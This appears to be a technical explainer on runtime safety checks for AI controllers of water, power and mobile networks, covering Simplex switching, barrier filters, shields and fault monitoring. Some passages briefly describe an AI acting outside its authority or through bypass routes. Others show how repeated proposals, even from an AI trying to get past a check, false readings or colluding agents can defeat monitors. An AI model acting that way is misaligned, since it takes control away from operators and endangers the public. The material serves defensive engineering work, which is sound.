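A barrier function condenses the state of the plant into one number, h, which measures how much room the backup has left. For the tank, let L be the level in centimetres and r the rate at which it is rising, in centimetres per second. At full flow, r is 0.5 and the valve needs 20 seconds to close, so in general it needs 40r seconds. The level meanwhile rises at r/2 on average, which makes 20r² centimetres in total. The room left is therefore

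h = 500 − L − 20r²

With the valve fully open, 20r² comes to 5 centimetres, as before. At half flow it is only 1.25.

For h to count as a barrier function, it must satisfy two conditions:

h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −σ(h(x)) when the backup controller chooses u

Here x is the state of the plant (for the tank, L and r), u is the command, and f gives the rate at which each part of the state changes. The left side of the second line is the rate at which h changes. The function σ is zero at zero and increases with h. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and may not fall at all once it reaches zero. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the plant stays safe.

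The tank passes this test exactly. While the backup closes the valve, r drops by 0.025 centimetres per second every second. The rising level reduces the remaining room, which lowers h at a rate of r, while the falling inflow raises h at a rate of 40r × 0.025, which is also r. The two effects cancel, so h stays constant until the valve has closed.

The switching rule follows from h. Suppose the AI's command is to leave the valve as it is until the next check. In those 5 seconds the level rises by 5r, so the AI may keep control as long as

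500 − L − 20r² − 5r > 0

This gives 4.925 metres at full flow, as before, and 4.975 metres at half flow. The AI can therefore use 5 more centimetres of the tank at half flow because the rule takes the valve into account.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. Their program estimates h one step ahead with a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a curve from its current value and rates of change. It subtracts an upper bound on the estimate's error and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the plant could cross an operating limit within one step, because the error bound holds only inside those limits. The researchers proved that a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule.

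Finding h is much harder for a real plant than for a tank. Damare and colleagues implemented two automatic methods. One searches among polynomials and works only when polynomials can describe the plant's behaviour. The other trains a small neural network to serve as h, then uses an optimisation program to search for any state in which the network breaks the conditions. If it finds one, training continues. A neural network is acceptable here because the optimisation program verifies it before it is used.

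### Switching, correcting and removing options

Handing the whole plant to the backup is a drastic response to one bad command. Engineers have developed two milder interventions that leave the AI partly in charge.

A control barrier function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the plant safe. If the AI proposes u_AI, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −σ(h(x))

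and sends the resulting u to the equipment. A safe command passes through unchanged. For the tank, take σ(h) = 0.05h and a filter that runs almost continuously. With the level rising at the full 0.5 centimetres per second, the AI may hold the valve open up to 4.85 metres. At 4.90 metres the filter requires the valve to close at half speed or faster, and at 4.95 metres at full speed. The filter begins to interfere earlier than the switching rule did, but much less abruptly.

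A shield tests options against a model of the plant and blocks any that would have an unsafe result, either before or after the AI chooses. It suits choices from a list, such as which power line to disconnect, where "the nearest safe command" has no obvious meaning.

| Intervention | Response to an unsafe command | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | The backup takes over completely | A verified backup and its recoverable set | The plant loses the AI's performance until control returns |
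| Correction (barrier filter) | The nearest safe command replaces it | A barrier function and a solver that is always fast enough | Rapid small corrections near the limit |
| Removal of options (shield) | The AI is left with the safe options | A model that can test each option in time | There may be no safe option left |

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare filters with Simplex for small computers with tight deadlines and favour Simplex. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. This is quick if the command affects the plant in a simple proportional way, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish on time or find any permitted command at all. Near the limit, small fluctuations can also turn the constraint on and off repeatedly,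 and this "chattering" wears out valves and motors.

Jäger and colleagues also consider blending, in which the backup's share of the command grows smoothly as the plant nears the limit. The two controllers' commands can cancel each other out, however, and the mixture is hard to prove safe. The researchers were presenting their own Simplex design, so they had reason to stress the problems of the alternatives, but their objections still seem right for a pump or a breaker. A filter looks better where a full handover would be costly and the controller has computing time to spare.

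### A neural controller on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their barrier-based Simplex on a model of a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generation that can run connected to the main grid or by itself. The model included solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. They ran it on RTDS, a simulator that the power industry uses to test equipment in real time.

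The safety requirement was to keep the voltage from the solar panels' inverter, which converts their output to alternating current, within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the power flowing. The AI was a neural network trained by trial and error over a million simulated steps, with a large penalty whenever its command would have triggered the switching rule. The switching rule ran every 3.2 milliseconds.

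Across three arrangements of the microgrid, the network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller, and then held it about four times closer to the target. The switching rule never triggered in these runs.

To find out how early the rule switches, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Without protection, the voltage passed the upper limit of 494.4 volts after an average of 130.2 steps. The rule handed control to the backup after 127.4 steps, at 492.1 volts. This was about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation, so the rule left very little of the permitted range unused. The droop controller can use such a short warning because it acts through electronics, whereas the tank's valve needed more than two thousand times as long.

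These figures come from 100 runs with one dummy controller, and with only the solar panels connected to the main grid. A controller that moved the voltage faster might have triggered the rule at a different point.

Damare and colleagues then attacked the network, using an algorithm to search for states that were very close to ordinary ones but would make the network issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, the algorithm found eight such cases in one arrangement of the microgrid, six in another and five in the last. In all 19 cases, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, but the voltage stayed within the limit with Simplex in place.

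That result follows from the proof, since the guarantee does not depend on anything the network does. The attack adds evidence that a well-trained network can fail in this way. The network had passed hundreds of ordinary runs without an intervention, and nobody would have found the 19 cases by watching it work. The attack targeted only the network. Falsifying the measurements that the switching rule relies on is a separate problem, and one of several ways to lose the guarantee.

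Damare and colleagues report that their rule only has to evaluate a polynomial of 41 to 92 terms. Earlier versions of Simplex with barrier functions calculated every state the plant could reach within the next period, which takes far more computation. The researchers don't give a running time for the rule, but they do give one for the AI. The network ran on a computer outside the campus, and each exchange with it took 4.34 milliseconds. This was longer than the control period, so every command arrived one period late.

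Jäger and colleagues timed their switching program on a mobile robot. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than a tenth of the robot's control period. These times don't carry over to a microgrid, because the hardware and the program were different. But a rule that occasionally took 4.13 milliseconds would miss a 3.2-millisecond deadline on those occasions, and an engineer who looked only at the average could overlook the problem.

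The microgrid experiment also included an extension called Neural Simplex, in which a module retrains the network while the backup is in control, using the rejected command as an example of what to avoid. The retrained network handled all of the attack states safely when the backup stayed in control for longer, but still failed on some when that period was shortest. Damare and colleagues tested the network on the same states that had prompted the retraining, so the result shows that it can unlearn known mistakes, but not how it would perform on new states.

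Retraining a controller in service also means the plant soon runs on a network that nobody has tested. Simplex can tolerate this better than most arrangements because safety depends on the backup, but performance could get worse without triggering a switch to the backup.

The first version required an accurate mathematical model of the microgrid and assumed that the battery was not switching between charging and discharging. The later version in *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) works with an approximate model if engineers can bound its error, and with equipment that changes between modes. The tests were again simulations, and control still passed to the backup only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

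### A shield for grid operation

Running a transmission grid involves choosing from a long list of actions, and the right backup is less clear than for keeping one voltage steady, a continuous task with a well-understood backup. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety shield on this problem in Grid2Op, a simulator researchers use to compare AI agents for grids.

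The AI could leave the grid alone or disconnect one line, which shifts that line's power onto the others. Before each action, the shield simulated the next step. If the action would have loaded any line above 98 per cent of its thermal limit, the shield blocked it and left the grid as it was.

Malik compared three controllers on a small test grid that had just lost a line. One was an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy, another was the same kind of policy with the shield, and the last combined the shield with a hierarchical policy, in which a higher level chooses goals for the layout of the grid and a lower level carries them out. The averages over 20 runs were:

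| Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Peak line loading (limit = 1) | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival but did not keep the grid safe, because the average peak loading with the shield was 1.14, well over the limit. This conflicts with Malik's description of safety as a property that the shield enforces however good or bad the policy is.

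A likely reason is that doing nothing is a poor backup after a line has failed. Power has already shifted to the remaining lines, and if they are overloaded, vetoing a bad action leaves them overloaded. The shield also checks only one step ahead, so it can approve an action that leads to a state with no safe options. In Simplex terms, it checks whether the next state is safe but not whether it is recoverable. Malik acknowledges this limit and proposes checking several steps ahead in future work.

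The hierarchical controller's perfect score is also hard to credit to the shield, which intervened only about once in every four runs. The policy itself apparently accounts for most of the score. The table of results does not include the hierarchical policy without the shield in the same stress test, which would be needed to separate their effects.

The shield also helped in normal conditions. Over 30 runs, the ordinary policy survived an average of 164.3 steps and the shielded one 187.6. Random actions behind a shield lasted only 102.1 steps, so the shield did not make up for a bad controller. On a much larger grid that the policies had never seen in training, every version survived all 200 steps, including the unshielded policy. That test was evidently too easy to show whether the shield was needed.

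Malik's paper is a single-author preprint that still has placeholder text where its charts should be, so these numbers need independent confirmation. The stress test is still a useful illustration of how a shield can fail without a proper backup.

### Doing without a verified backup

Verifying a backup in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. For plants that respond in simple, proportional ways, engineers can calculate a suitable controller and its recoverable set directly, but there is no general method for other plants. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this problem by verifying individual plans while the system runs, instead of the backup controller beforehand.

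At each step the AI proposes one command. The backup, which may itself be an unverified neural network, extends that command into a complete plan that ends in a safe condition. A decision program then simulates the plan. If the plan stays within the limits indefinitely, the program stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the AI proposed. If the plan fails the check, the program discards it and continues with the last plan that passed.

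Suppose the tank's level is 4.905 metres and the AI proposes filling at the full rate for 5 seconds. The backup adds "then close the valve and leave it closed". The level would rise by 2.5 centimetres during those 5 seconds and by another 5 centimetres afterwards, reaching 4.98 metres, so the plan passes. Five seconds later the level is 4.93 metres and the AI again proposes full flow. This plan would end at 5.005 metres, so it fails. The program switches to the stored plan, whose next instruction is to close the valve, and the level stops at 4.98 metres as predicted.

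Nobody had to calculate a threshold in advance. If the backup had contained an error and proposed opening the valve wider, the program would have rejected that plan too. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as it starts with one safe plan and the decision program is correct. This holds because the program always has a plan that is safe from the present state onwards, and replaces it only with another that has passed the same check.

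They also proved a property they call transparency. If the AI's commands never rule out a safe plan, and the other two parts always find and accept such a plan when one exists, the AI operates as it would without supervision. This matters because a decision program that rejected everything would also be safe, but it would never let the AI act.

The method needs a lot more computing during operation, since the program has to simulate a whole plan at every step. If the system is uncertain, the program has to calculate all the states that could result. If it finishes late, the stored plan still keeps the plant safe, but the AI loses control even though it may have been working perfectly. The method also needs an accurate model of the system at run time, though Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional verification needs one as well.

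The requirement that a plan remain safe forever may be the bigger obstacle for infrastructure. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a water system has to keep supplying the town. Closing the inlet valve prevents an overflow indefinitely, but the tank will eventually run dry, so the plan isn't safe if an empty tank also counts as harm. The plan would have to end with a flow that matches demand, which nobody knows exactly. The problem is much worse for a power grid, which can't simply stop. The published tests involved groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. In the F-16 simulations, neural networks that caused collisions on their own kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart with Black-Box Simplex.

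As a compromise, Jäger and colleagues prepare several verified backups for different conditions, each with its own recoverable set, and let the switching program choose among them at run time. A waterworks might have one backup that throttles the inlet valve and another that opens a drain. The AI may then keep control wherever at least one backup could still recover. Most of the heavy calculation stays in the design phase, but engineers have more controllers to verify and maintain.

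### Giving control back

Once the backup has brought the plant well within safe limits, there is a good case for returning control to the AI, which usually performs better. The safety guarantee still holds after a careless return, because the switching rule applies again from the AI's first command, but the equipment can suffer. If the AI regained control of the tank as soon as the level dropped below 4.925 metres, it might open the valve, lose control again within seconds and repeat this all day until the valve wore out.

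Two controllers that are each stable can produce growing oscillations if control alternates between them too quickly. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, the minimum period a controller must stay in charge so that the system can settle. A looser version, the average dwell time, allows an occasional quick switch as long as switches are far enough apart on average.

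The other common measure is to set the return threshold well away from the switching threshold. The tank's AI might regain control only once the level drops below 4.80 metres. Even with the valve fully open, the level would then take 25 seconds to get back to 4.925 metres.

Damare and colleagues combine distance and time in one condition. Control returns to the network when

h ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

where η is the length of a control period and m is a number of periods that the engineer chooses. In words, there must be enough room to last for m periods at the present rate of change. The plant must also be at least m periods' worth of movement away from its operating limits. With the solar panels connected to the main grid, settings of m = 2, 3 and 4 kept the backup in control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 periods, or roughly 22 to 51 milliseconds. The condition is a rule of thumb and does not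 guarantee m quiet periods. The researchers could have made it strict by assuming the fastest possible change, but that might have kept the network out for longer than necessary.

In its basic form, Black-Box Simplex returns control to the AI as soon as one of the AI's commands leads to an acceptable plan. This suits aircraft that must avoid each other and then carry on, but one would want to add a waiting period for a pump or a breaker.

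A handover in either direction can also jolt the equipment. An ordinary control loop keeps a running total of past errors and uses it to set the valve. If the loop has been idle for weeks while its total kept growing, its first command may be to open the valve all the way. The usual remedy is to make the idle controller track the actual valve position, so that it starts from there when it takes over. Google's data centre cooling system deals with the same problem by transferring control gradually to the local automation.

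All these return rules depend on the condition of the plant, not on why the AI lost control. That is fine after a brief disturbance, but if the model has drifted or an intruder is sending the commands, the AI will drive the plant back to its safety limit each time it regains control, and each return leaves less margin for unexpected events. It helps to count handovers and, after, say, three in an hour, keep the backup in control until an engineer has found the cause.

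## When does a verified backup still fail to protect?

The safety proofs behind Simplex and its variants assume that the model of the plant is correct, that the switching program has accurate information about the plant's state, that the AI cannot reach the equipment without going through the check, and that the backup can still change the outcome. At a water works or in a mobile network, someone has to keep these assumptions true for years while valves wear, contractors add connections and demand grows.

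### How the assumptions fail

The storage tank shows how a correct model can go out of date. Its switching rule takes control from the AI when the sensor reads 4.895 metres, a threshold that assumes the inlet valve closes in 20 seconds. If the valve has stiffened and needs 30 seconds, the level rises by 7.5 centimetres during closing instead of 5. Usually nothing spills, because the rule also allows 3 centimetres for sensor error, and an accurate sensor leaves that allowance unused. The tank overflows only if the sensor also reads low. Until then, the wear can be detected only by timing the valve.

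The usual remedy for model errors is a wider margin, which works when someone can say how large the error might be. Designing for a 30-second valve, for example, lowers the threshold by 2.5 centimetres and makes the tank safe again. But a margin can't make up for a model that gets the equipment's basic behaviour wrong. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a 5G test network with five phones. A controller that used fixed rules and no AI divided one cell's radio capacity among three "slices", virtual networks that each get a share. Over about nine busy minutes, slices exceeded their configured maximum in 39 per cent of the measurements, judging by the traffic they carried. The base station's software apparently treated the maximum as a weighting rather than a ceiling. A switching rule that relied on that ceiling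 could therefore be wrong even if it passed every verification.

The AI may also have an undocumented route to the equipment that bypasses the check, such as a vendor's maintenance link. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) shows that if the AI can command the equipment directly with probability p, the chance of an unsafe action is at least p times the share of its commands that are unsafe. Nobody has verified that share, because Simplex is designed to work without verifying the AI. Designers can also build a bypass into the check, for example by waiving it whenever the AI reports high confidence. Letting the AI shorten the list of permitted actions is harmless, because every remaining action has passed the check.

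Finally, the backup may be too weak. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) simulated a mobile network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell. When one cell received extra traffic, the backup kept the network within its limits at up to 2 additional sessions per period, but not at 5. The monitor's readings were correct throughout and it switched to the backup when it should have, but the backup didn't have enough control over the load. Similarly, load shedding in Spain in 2025 started as designed but could not bring the voltage down.

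Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing down the conditions under which each learned component should work, such as sensor quality, delays and the range of situations it can handle. When a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of a guess. The paper is a research agenda and does not test this idea, but the idea takes little work to adopt. For the tank, the list would include the valve's closing time and the date of its next test.

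### Repeated proposals

The original Simplex design checks one command per cycle, but many newer AI systems generate proposals until one passes. For example, a language-model agent planning how to reroute power might submit a plan, have it rejected and submit another. Wan and colleagues show that retries can undermine any check with a small chance of error on each proposal.

Suppose that the check wrongly passes an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time, and that everything the AI proposes is unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals passes is

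1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

| Proposals | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% |

In the worst case, the check's errors never coincide, so their probabilities add up. If the check instead errs on either all the proposals or none, the chance of at least one error stays at 5 per cent however often the AI tries. All of this can happen even if the AI isn't trying to defeat the check.

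A real AI will also propose safe actions, and the share of its proposals that are safe greatly affects how often an unsafe one is the first to pass the check. If the check passes 95 per cent of safe proposals and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, the first to pass is unsafe 5 per cent of the time when half the proposals are safe, but 84 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred is. Safe actions are likely to be scarcest in an emergency, so a check that has worked well for years could fail in one.

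One remedy is to limit the number of tries and make the check stricter. With at most 50 tries and an error rate of 0.1 per cent on each, the total chance of an error is again no more than 5 per cent, though a check that strict will probably also reject more safe actions.

Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole set of allowed actions at once. The program finds every plant state consistent with the sensor readings and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the tank's inlet is nearly closed and the sensor reads 4.92 metres, with a possible error of 3 centimetres. The true level could be as high as 4.95 metres, so the tank's barrier rule permits any inflow up to 0.39 centimetres per second, or 78 per cent of full flow. The AI gains nothing by proposing a thousand settings in a row, because the program rejects any setting above 0.39 and all the others are safe.

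They prove that certifying the whole set is both necessary and sufficient for limiting the chance of an unsafe action whatever the AI does, even if it knows the true state of the plant and is trying to get past the check. Engineers can then retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety analysis. The total risk over a period of operation has three parts:

chance of harm ≤ chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range + chance of an error in the check, added up over all checks + remaining risk in the backup's own safety case

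The middle term is zero if the check is a fixed calculation, as it is for the tank. If it is a statistical test, even tiny error rates add up. A check every 5 seconds runs 17,280 times a day, so an error rate of one in a million checks could contribute as much as 1.7 per cent a day.

The estimated range can also easily be too narrow. If a plant has 13 independent sensors and each one's error band contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, all 13 bands contain their true values at once only 51 per cent of the time. The bands have to be about 50 per cent wider to raise that figure to 95 per cent.

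The draft contains proofs but no experiments. It also does not cover how to calculate the set of safe actions, which is often the hardest part for a real plant.

### When two states look the same

Even a perfect calculation can't make up for information that the sensors don't provide. Suppose a pump feeds a water main through a valve, and the control room's display shows the last command sent to the valve instead of its position. Starting the pump at full speed is safe if the valve is open, but bursts the pipe if the valve has stuck shut. All the readings are the same in both cases until the pump starts.

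Wan and colleagues prove a limit for situations like this:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the check allows the unsafe action when the valve is stuck, and β is the chance that it refuses the safe action when the valve is open. (This β is not the share of common-cause failures.) The last term, δ, measures how different the readings are in the two states, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap.

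If the readings are the same whether the valve is open or stuck, a check that lets the pump start 99 times in 100 when the valve is open will also let it start 99 times in 100 when the valve is stuck. A noisy position sensor with δ = 0.9 reduces the minimum α from 0.99 to 0.09. To get α down to 0.001 without refusing more than 1 per cent of safe starts, δ has to be at least 0.989, so the sensor must almost always distinguish an open valve from a stuck one. These values of α are probabilities given that the valve is stuck, so the overall risk also depends on how often it sticks.

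More data from the same sensors may not help. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, proves that if the sensors miss any part of what makes an action unsafe, no amount of observation can certify that action for every state that fits the readings. In the pump example, the operator could check the valve's last command repeatedly and learn nothing about its position.

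Engineers can still run the plant safely despite this limit. They can rule out the dangerous state by design, for instance by adding a relief valve that protects the pipe even if the main valve is shut. They can also allow only actions that are safe in both states, such as starting the pump at low speed. A rise in pressure would then reveal the stuck valve. Otherwise the backup has to take over, which here might mean leaving the pump off until someone has checked the valve.

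### False readings

A measurement can also be false because a sensor has failed or someone has tampered with it. When two level gauges disagree, nobody can tell from the gauges alone which one is wrong. With three gauges, the two that agree are correct, provided that no more than one is false. Al-Eryani extends this reasoning to networks whose readings are related but do not duplicate each other.

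In a mobile network, many readings come from phones, which the operator doesn't control. Cryptography can prove which phone sent a report, but not that the report is true. Other readings, such as counts of admitted calls, come from inside the base station, where a phone cannot forge them.

Let x be the loads on all the cells and Hx the part that matters for safety, such as the load on the cells around a hospital. If up to q channels may be false, the condition is

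for every set S of 2q channels: identical readings over time outside S ⇒ identical Hx

After discarding any 2q channels, the monitor must still be able to work out the safety-relevant load from the remaining channels and its model of the network. The number is 2q because the monitor doesn't know which channels are false. The same readings may have two explanations, each with a different group of q false channels, and the monitor can tell which is right only by using channels outside both groups. Three level gauges meet the condition for q = 1, since the monitor can get the level from any one of them.

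Al-Eryani proves, for a simplified model without measurement noise, that a monitor that leaves the AI in charge throughout the normal range can guarantee safety only if this condition holds. The number of false channels the network can tolerate depends on what counts as a safety matter. A simulated ring of six cells tolerated one false channel if safety depended on every cell, two if it depended on a single cell, and three if it depended only on the total load. An operator who chooses the total-load definition because it tolerates the most false channels will have a monitor that misses a single overloaded cell.

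Independent sensors matter most in these results. The ring had six channels derived from phones. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the network tolerated one false channel. Three trusted counters were enough to determine the state alone, so all six phone channels could be false at once. Surprisingly, two adjacent counters did better on this ring than two far apart, though Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse the result. Engineers therefore have to calculate the placement, which they can do before building anything. The program took 183 seconds for a simulated network of 500 cells. A water works could apply the same principle by wiring a level switch directly to the switching program, separate from the SCADA readings.

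A network that doesn't meet the condition can still be safe if the monitor checks every state that fits the readings and switches to the backup when any of them is too close to the limit. In a simulated attack, this monitor switched at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58 of the limit. A monitor that used only one plausible state never switched, and the load reached 53 times the limit. The first monitor also had to correct for the age of its readings, and without that correction it switched too late. An ordinary least-squares estimate, which Al-Eryani calls current practice, also switched in time, so some simple monitors can work despite false readings.

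This protection reduces availability, because anyone who can falsify enough readings can force the network onto its backup at any time, and the backup then has to provide acceptable service for as long as that lasts. Measurement noise reduces availability further. If v is the limit on the noise and γ measures how strongly the remaining readings respond to a change in Hx, the states that fit the readings can differ by up to 2v/γ. In the example, the AI was supposed to run at up to 0.20 of the limit and the monitor switched to the backup at 0.30, which left a gap of 0.10. Noise of 0.03 gave a spread of 0.07, which fits within the gap. Noise of 0.1 gave a spread of 0.22, so the monitor could no longer let the AI use its whole normal range.

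The condition is also sensitive to errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from the network's own data, an error of only 0.14 per cent raised the calculated number of tolerable false channels from one to three. The increase was spurious because it relied on differences in the readings far too small to measure. Ignoring those differences brought the number back to one.

Comparing AI agents' messages with each other cannot replace measurement. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. It detected an agent that was simply wrong but missed an attack in which all the agents reasoned correctly from false data.

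These results come from one author's simplified model, mostly with six cells, which assumes that the same channels carry false data throughout. Its method for reconstructing the state is also too slow for a live network. The exact numbers will not carry over to other systems, but a few measurements that no outsider can influence will probably be valuable there too.

### Several controllers on one network

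Two pumping stations share a transformer that can supply 10 megawatts, of which 4 are in use. Each station has its own AI and its own check. Both AIs propose to start a 4-megawatt pump, both checks show 6 megawatts free, and both pumps start. The transformer now has to supply 12 megawatts, although starting either pump alone would have been safe.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review this problem in telecommunications, where controllers with different goals can act on the same equipment. In their illustrative scenario, an energy controller detects little traffic and issues a command to switch off a carrier, a block of radio spectrum that a cell uses. The check approves the command. Before it takes effect, a second controller predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity, so an approval that was correct when given is wrong by the time the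 carrier would switch off.

Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approval and checking them again just before the action. In the scenario, the energy controller would then lower the carrier's power instead of switching it off. They have not tested the design. The control loops run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, which leaves little time for the check. They also found no existing method that assures a combination of different controllers while the network around them keeps changing.

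Such conflicts also occurred on the physical 5G test network, though again with rule-based software. The controller that divided capacity among the slices could never allocate more than 100 per cent, because its rules conserved the total. Sinha and colleagues then added a scheduler that guaranteed one phone in each of the three slices 40 per cent of the cell, or 120 per cent in total. In 17 minutes their detector logged 147 episodes in which a guarantee exceeded its slice's share and 49 in which the guarantees exceeded the whole cell. The counts are little guide to how common conflicts would be in practice, since the researchers set this one up on purpose and no slice could receive more than 39 per cent. But the slicing controller's rule about the total held throughout, and it did not prevent the conflict.

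Conflicts can also arise when applications have opposed goals. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) studies one application that saves energy by giving users less radio capacity and another that raises speeds by giving them more. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a tool that tests applications in a sandbox and blocks bad combinations before deployment, but doesn't resolve later conflicts over individual commands. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) handles conflicts during operation by waiting to see whether the signal is likely to recover by itself, which is reasonable for a weak phone signal but not for an overloaded transformer. In simulation, this approach avoided 30 per cent of unnecessary interventions.

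Wan and colleagues' guarantee covers a single check on a single route to the equipment, and they say several checks would need a new analysis. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* offers one. Every controller gets its own backup and switching rule, and neighbours split each shared limit equally. If both stay within their half, they keep to the whole limit without needing to know each other's plans. But without coordination, each station at the transformer could add only 3 megawatts, so neither could start its 4-megawatt pump, although there was room for one of them.

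In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, distributed Simplex prevented the near-collisions that occurred without it, and the backups were in control only 2.5 per cent of the time. The evidence for infrastructure is limited to a two-second simulation of a small microgrid, with voltage limits of 40 per cent below normal and 20 per cent above. The proof also holds only if every controller uses the scheme, all the units are of the same type and each one measures its neighbours accurately. Robots in a flock can meet these conditions, but an energy controller and a capacity controller from different vendors probably can't.

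Written contracts look more promising when controllers differ in kind. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, each component has a contract that lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees, and the system checks during operation that the contracts hold. On the 5G test network, the scheduler's contract would have had to assume that every slice gets at least 40 per cent of the cell. No slicing controller can guarantee that to three slices, so engineers would have found the conflict from the contracts alone.

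## How can a malfunction be detected early?

Simplex and its variants act late, a few centimetres or milliseconds before harm, and only against harm for which an engineer has set a limit. Detecting the malfunction can give people hours or weeks more to respond. It can also reveal an AI that wastes chemicals or degrades service without coming near any limit.

To detect a malfunction early, operators can monitor the data that goes into the AI, the AI's confidence in its output, the commands it issues, and the plant's response. Each reveals only some malfunctions.

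| Malfunction | Inputs | Confidence | Actions | Plant's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops responding | Look normal | No output to judge | Commands stop or freeze within seconds | Changes late |
| Acts on bad input | Implausible, or contradict another sensor | Sometimes low | Sometimes unusual | Wrong, if an unaffected sensor measures it |
| Drift | Look normal unless the inputs themselves change | Sometimes low | Usually look normal | Prediction errors grow |
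| Wrong target | Look normal | High | Sometimes differ from another controller's | Wrong only in what the target leaves out |
| Acts outside its authority | Usually look normal | High | Visible if the log identifies the AI | Changes late |

Pursuing the wrong target is the hardest malfunction to detect, because someone has to measure what the AI's objective left out, such as the water still in the storage tanks each afternoon. A good command log makes it easy to detect an AI acting outside its authority, which is nearly impossible with a bad log. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends logging the AI under its own identity, distinct from any user or machine. Otherwise, if the AI uses an operator's password, the log attributes its commands to the operator.

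### Limits, balances and plant models

The simplest monitors put limits on a value and on how fast it changes. If the chlorine analyser at the waterworks normally reads between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre and never moves by more than 0.2 between readings, a value outside that range or a larger jump triggers an alarm. It also helps to flag values that change too little. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a reading that stays the same to the last digit for twenty minutes probably comes from a frozen sensor.

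A similar test works for the AI, which can attach a counter to its output that increases only when it completes a calculation. If the counter stops, the AI has stopped, even if its server still responds. These checks are fast and use few resources, but they miss any wrong value that looks plausible.

Physical invariants catch some of those. An invariant is a relation that must hold whatever the AI does, and for a water tank it is

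water in − water out = change in storage

Suppose the meters show 600 cubic metres an hour entering a tank and 450 leaving. Storage should grow by 150 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 50 centimetres if the tank's floor covers 300 square metres. If the level rises by only 40 centimetres in an hour, 30 cubic metres are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking or one of the instruments may be wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which. After five minutes the gap would have been less than a centimetre, too small for many level sensors. Waiting longer makes a leak easier to detect, but small meter errors also add up.

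A plant model extends balance checks to quantities that don't balance exactly. It predicts each measurement, and the residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. If the pump adds 1,200 grams of chlorine to 600 cubic metres of water each hour, the dose is 2 milligrams per litre. The river water normally uses up 0.5 milligrams per litre immediately, so the analyser should read 1.5. A reading of 1.1 gives a residual of −0.4, which is large if residuals normally vary by about 0.1. The pump may be clogged, the analyser fouled or the river dirtier than usual.

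This kind of residual detects faulty equipment and data, and changes in the plant that may soon make the AI's own model wrong, but it does not detect bad commands. If the AI doubles the dose to 4 milligrams per litre, the model predicts a reading of 3.5, the analyser measures 3.5 and the residual is zero.

Detecting errors from residuals also requires redundancy, meaning more measurements than the model needs. Grid operators calculate the state of the grid that best fits all their readings and treat readings with large residuals as bad data. In local distribution grids, which have few sensors, the calculated state tends to follow whatever the sensors report. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated such a grid with 26 solar installations. Only about 1 per cent of an error in a typical reading of a solar unit's power appeared in that reading's own residual, because the calculated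 state shifted to fit the rest.

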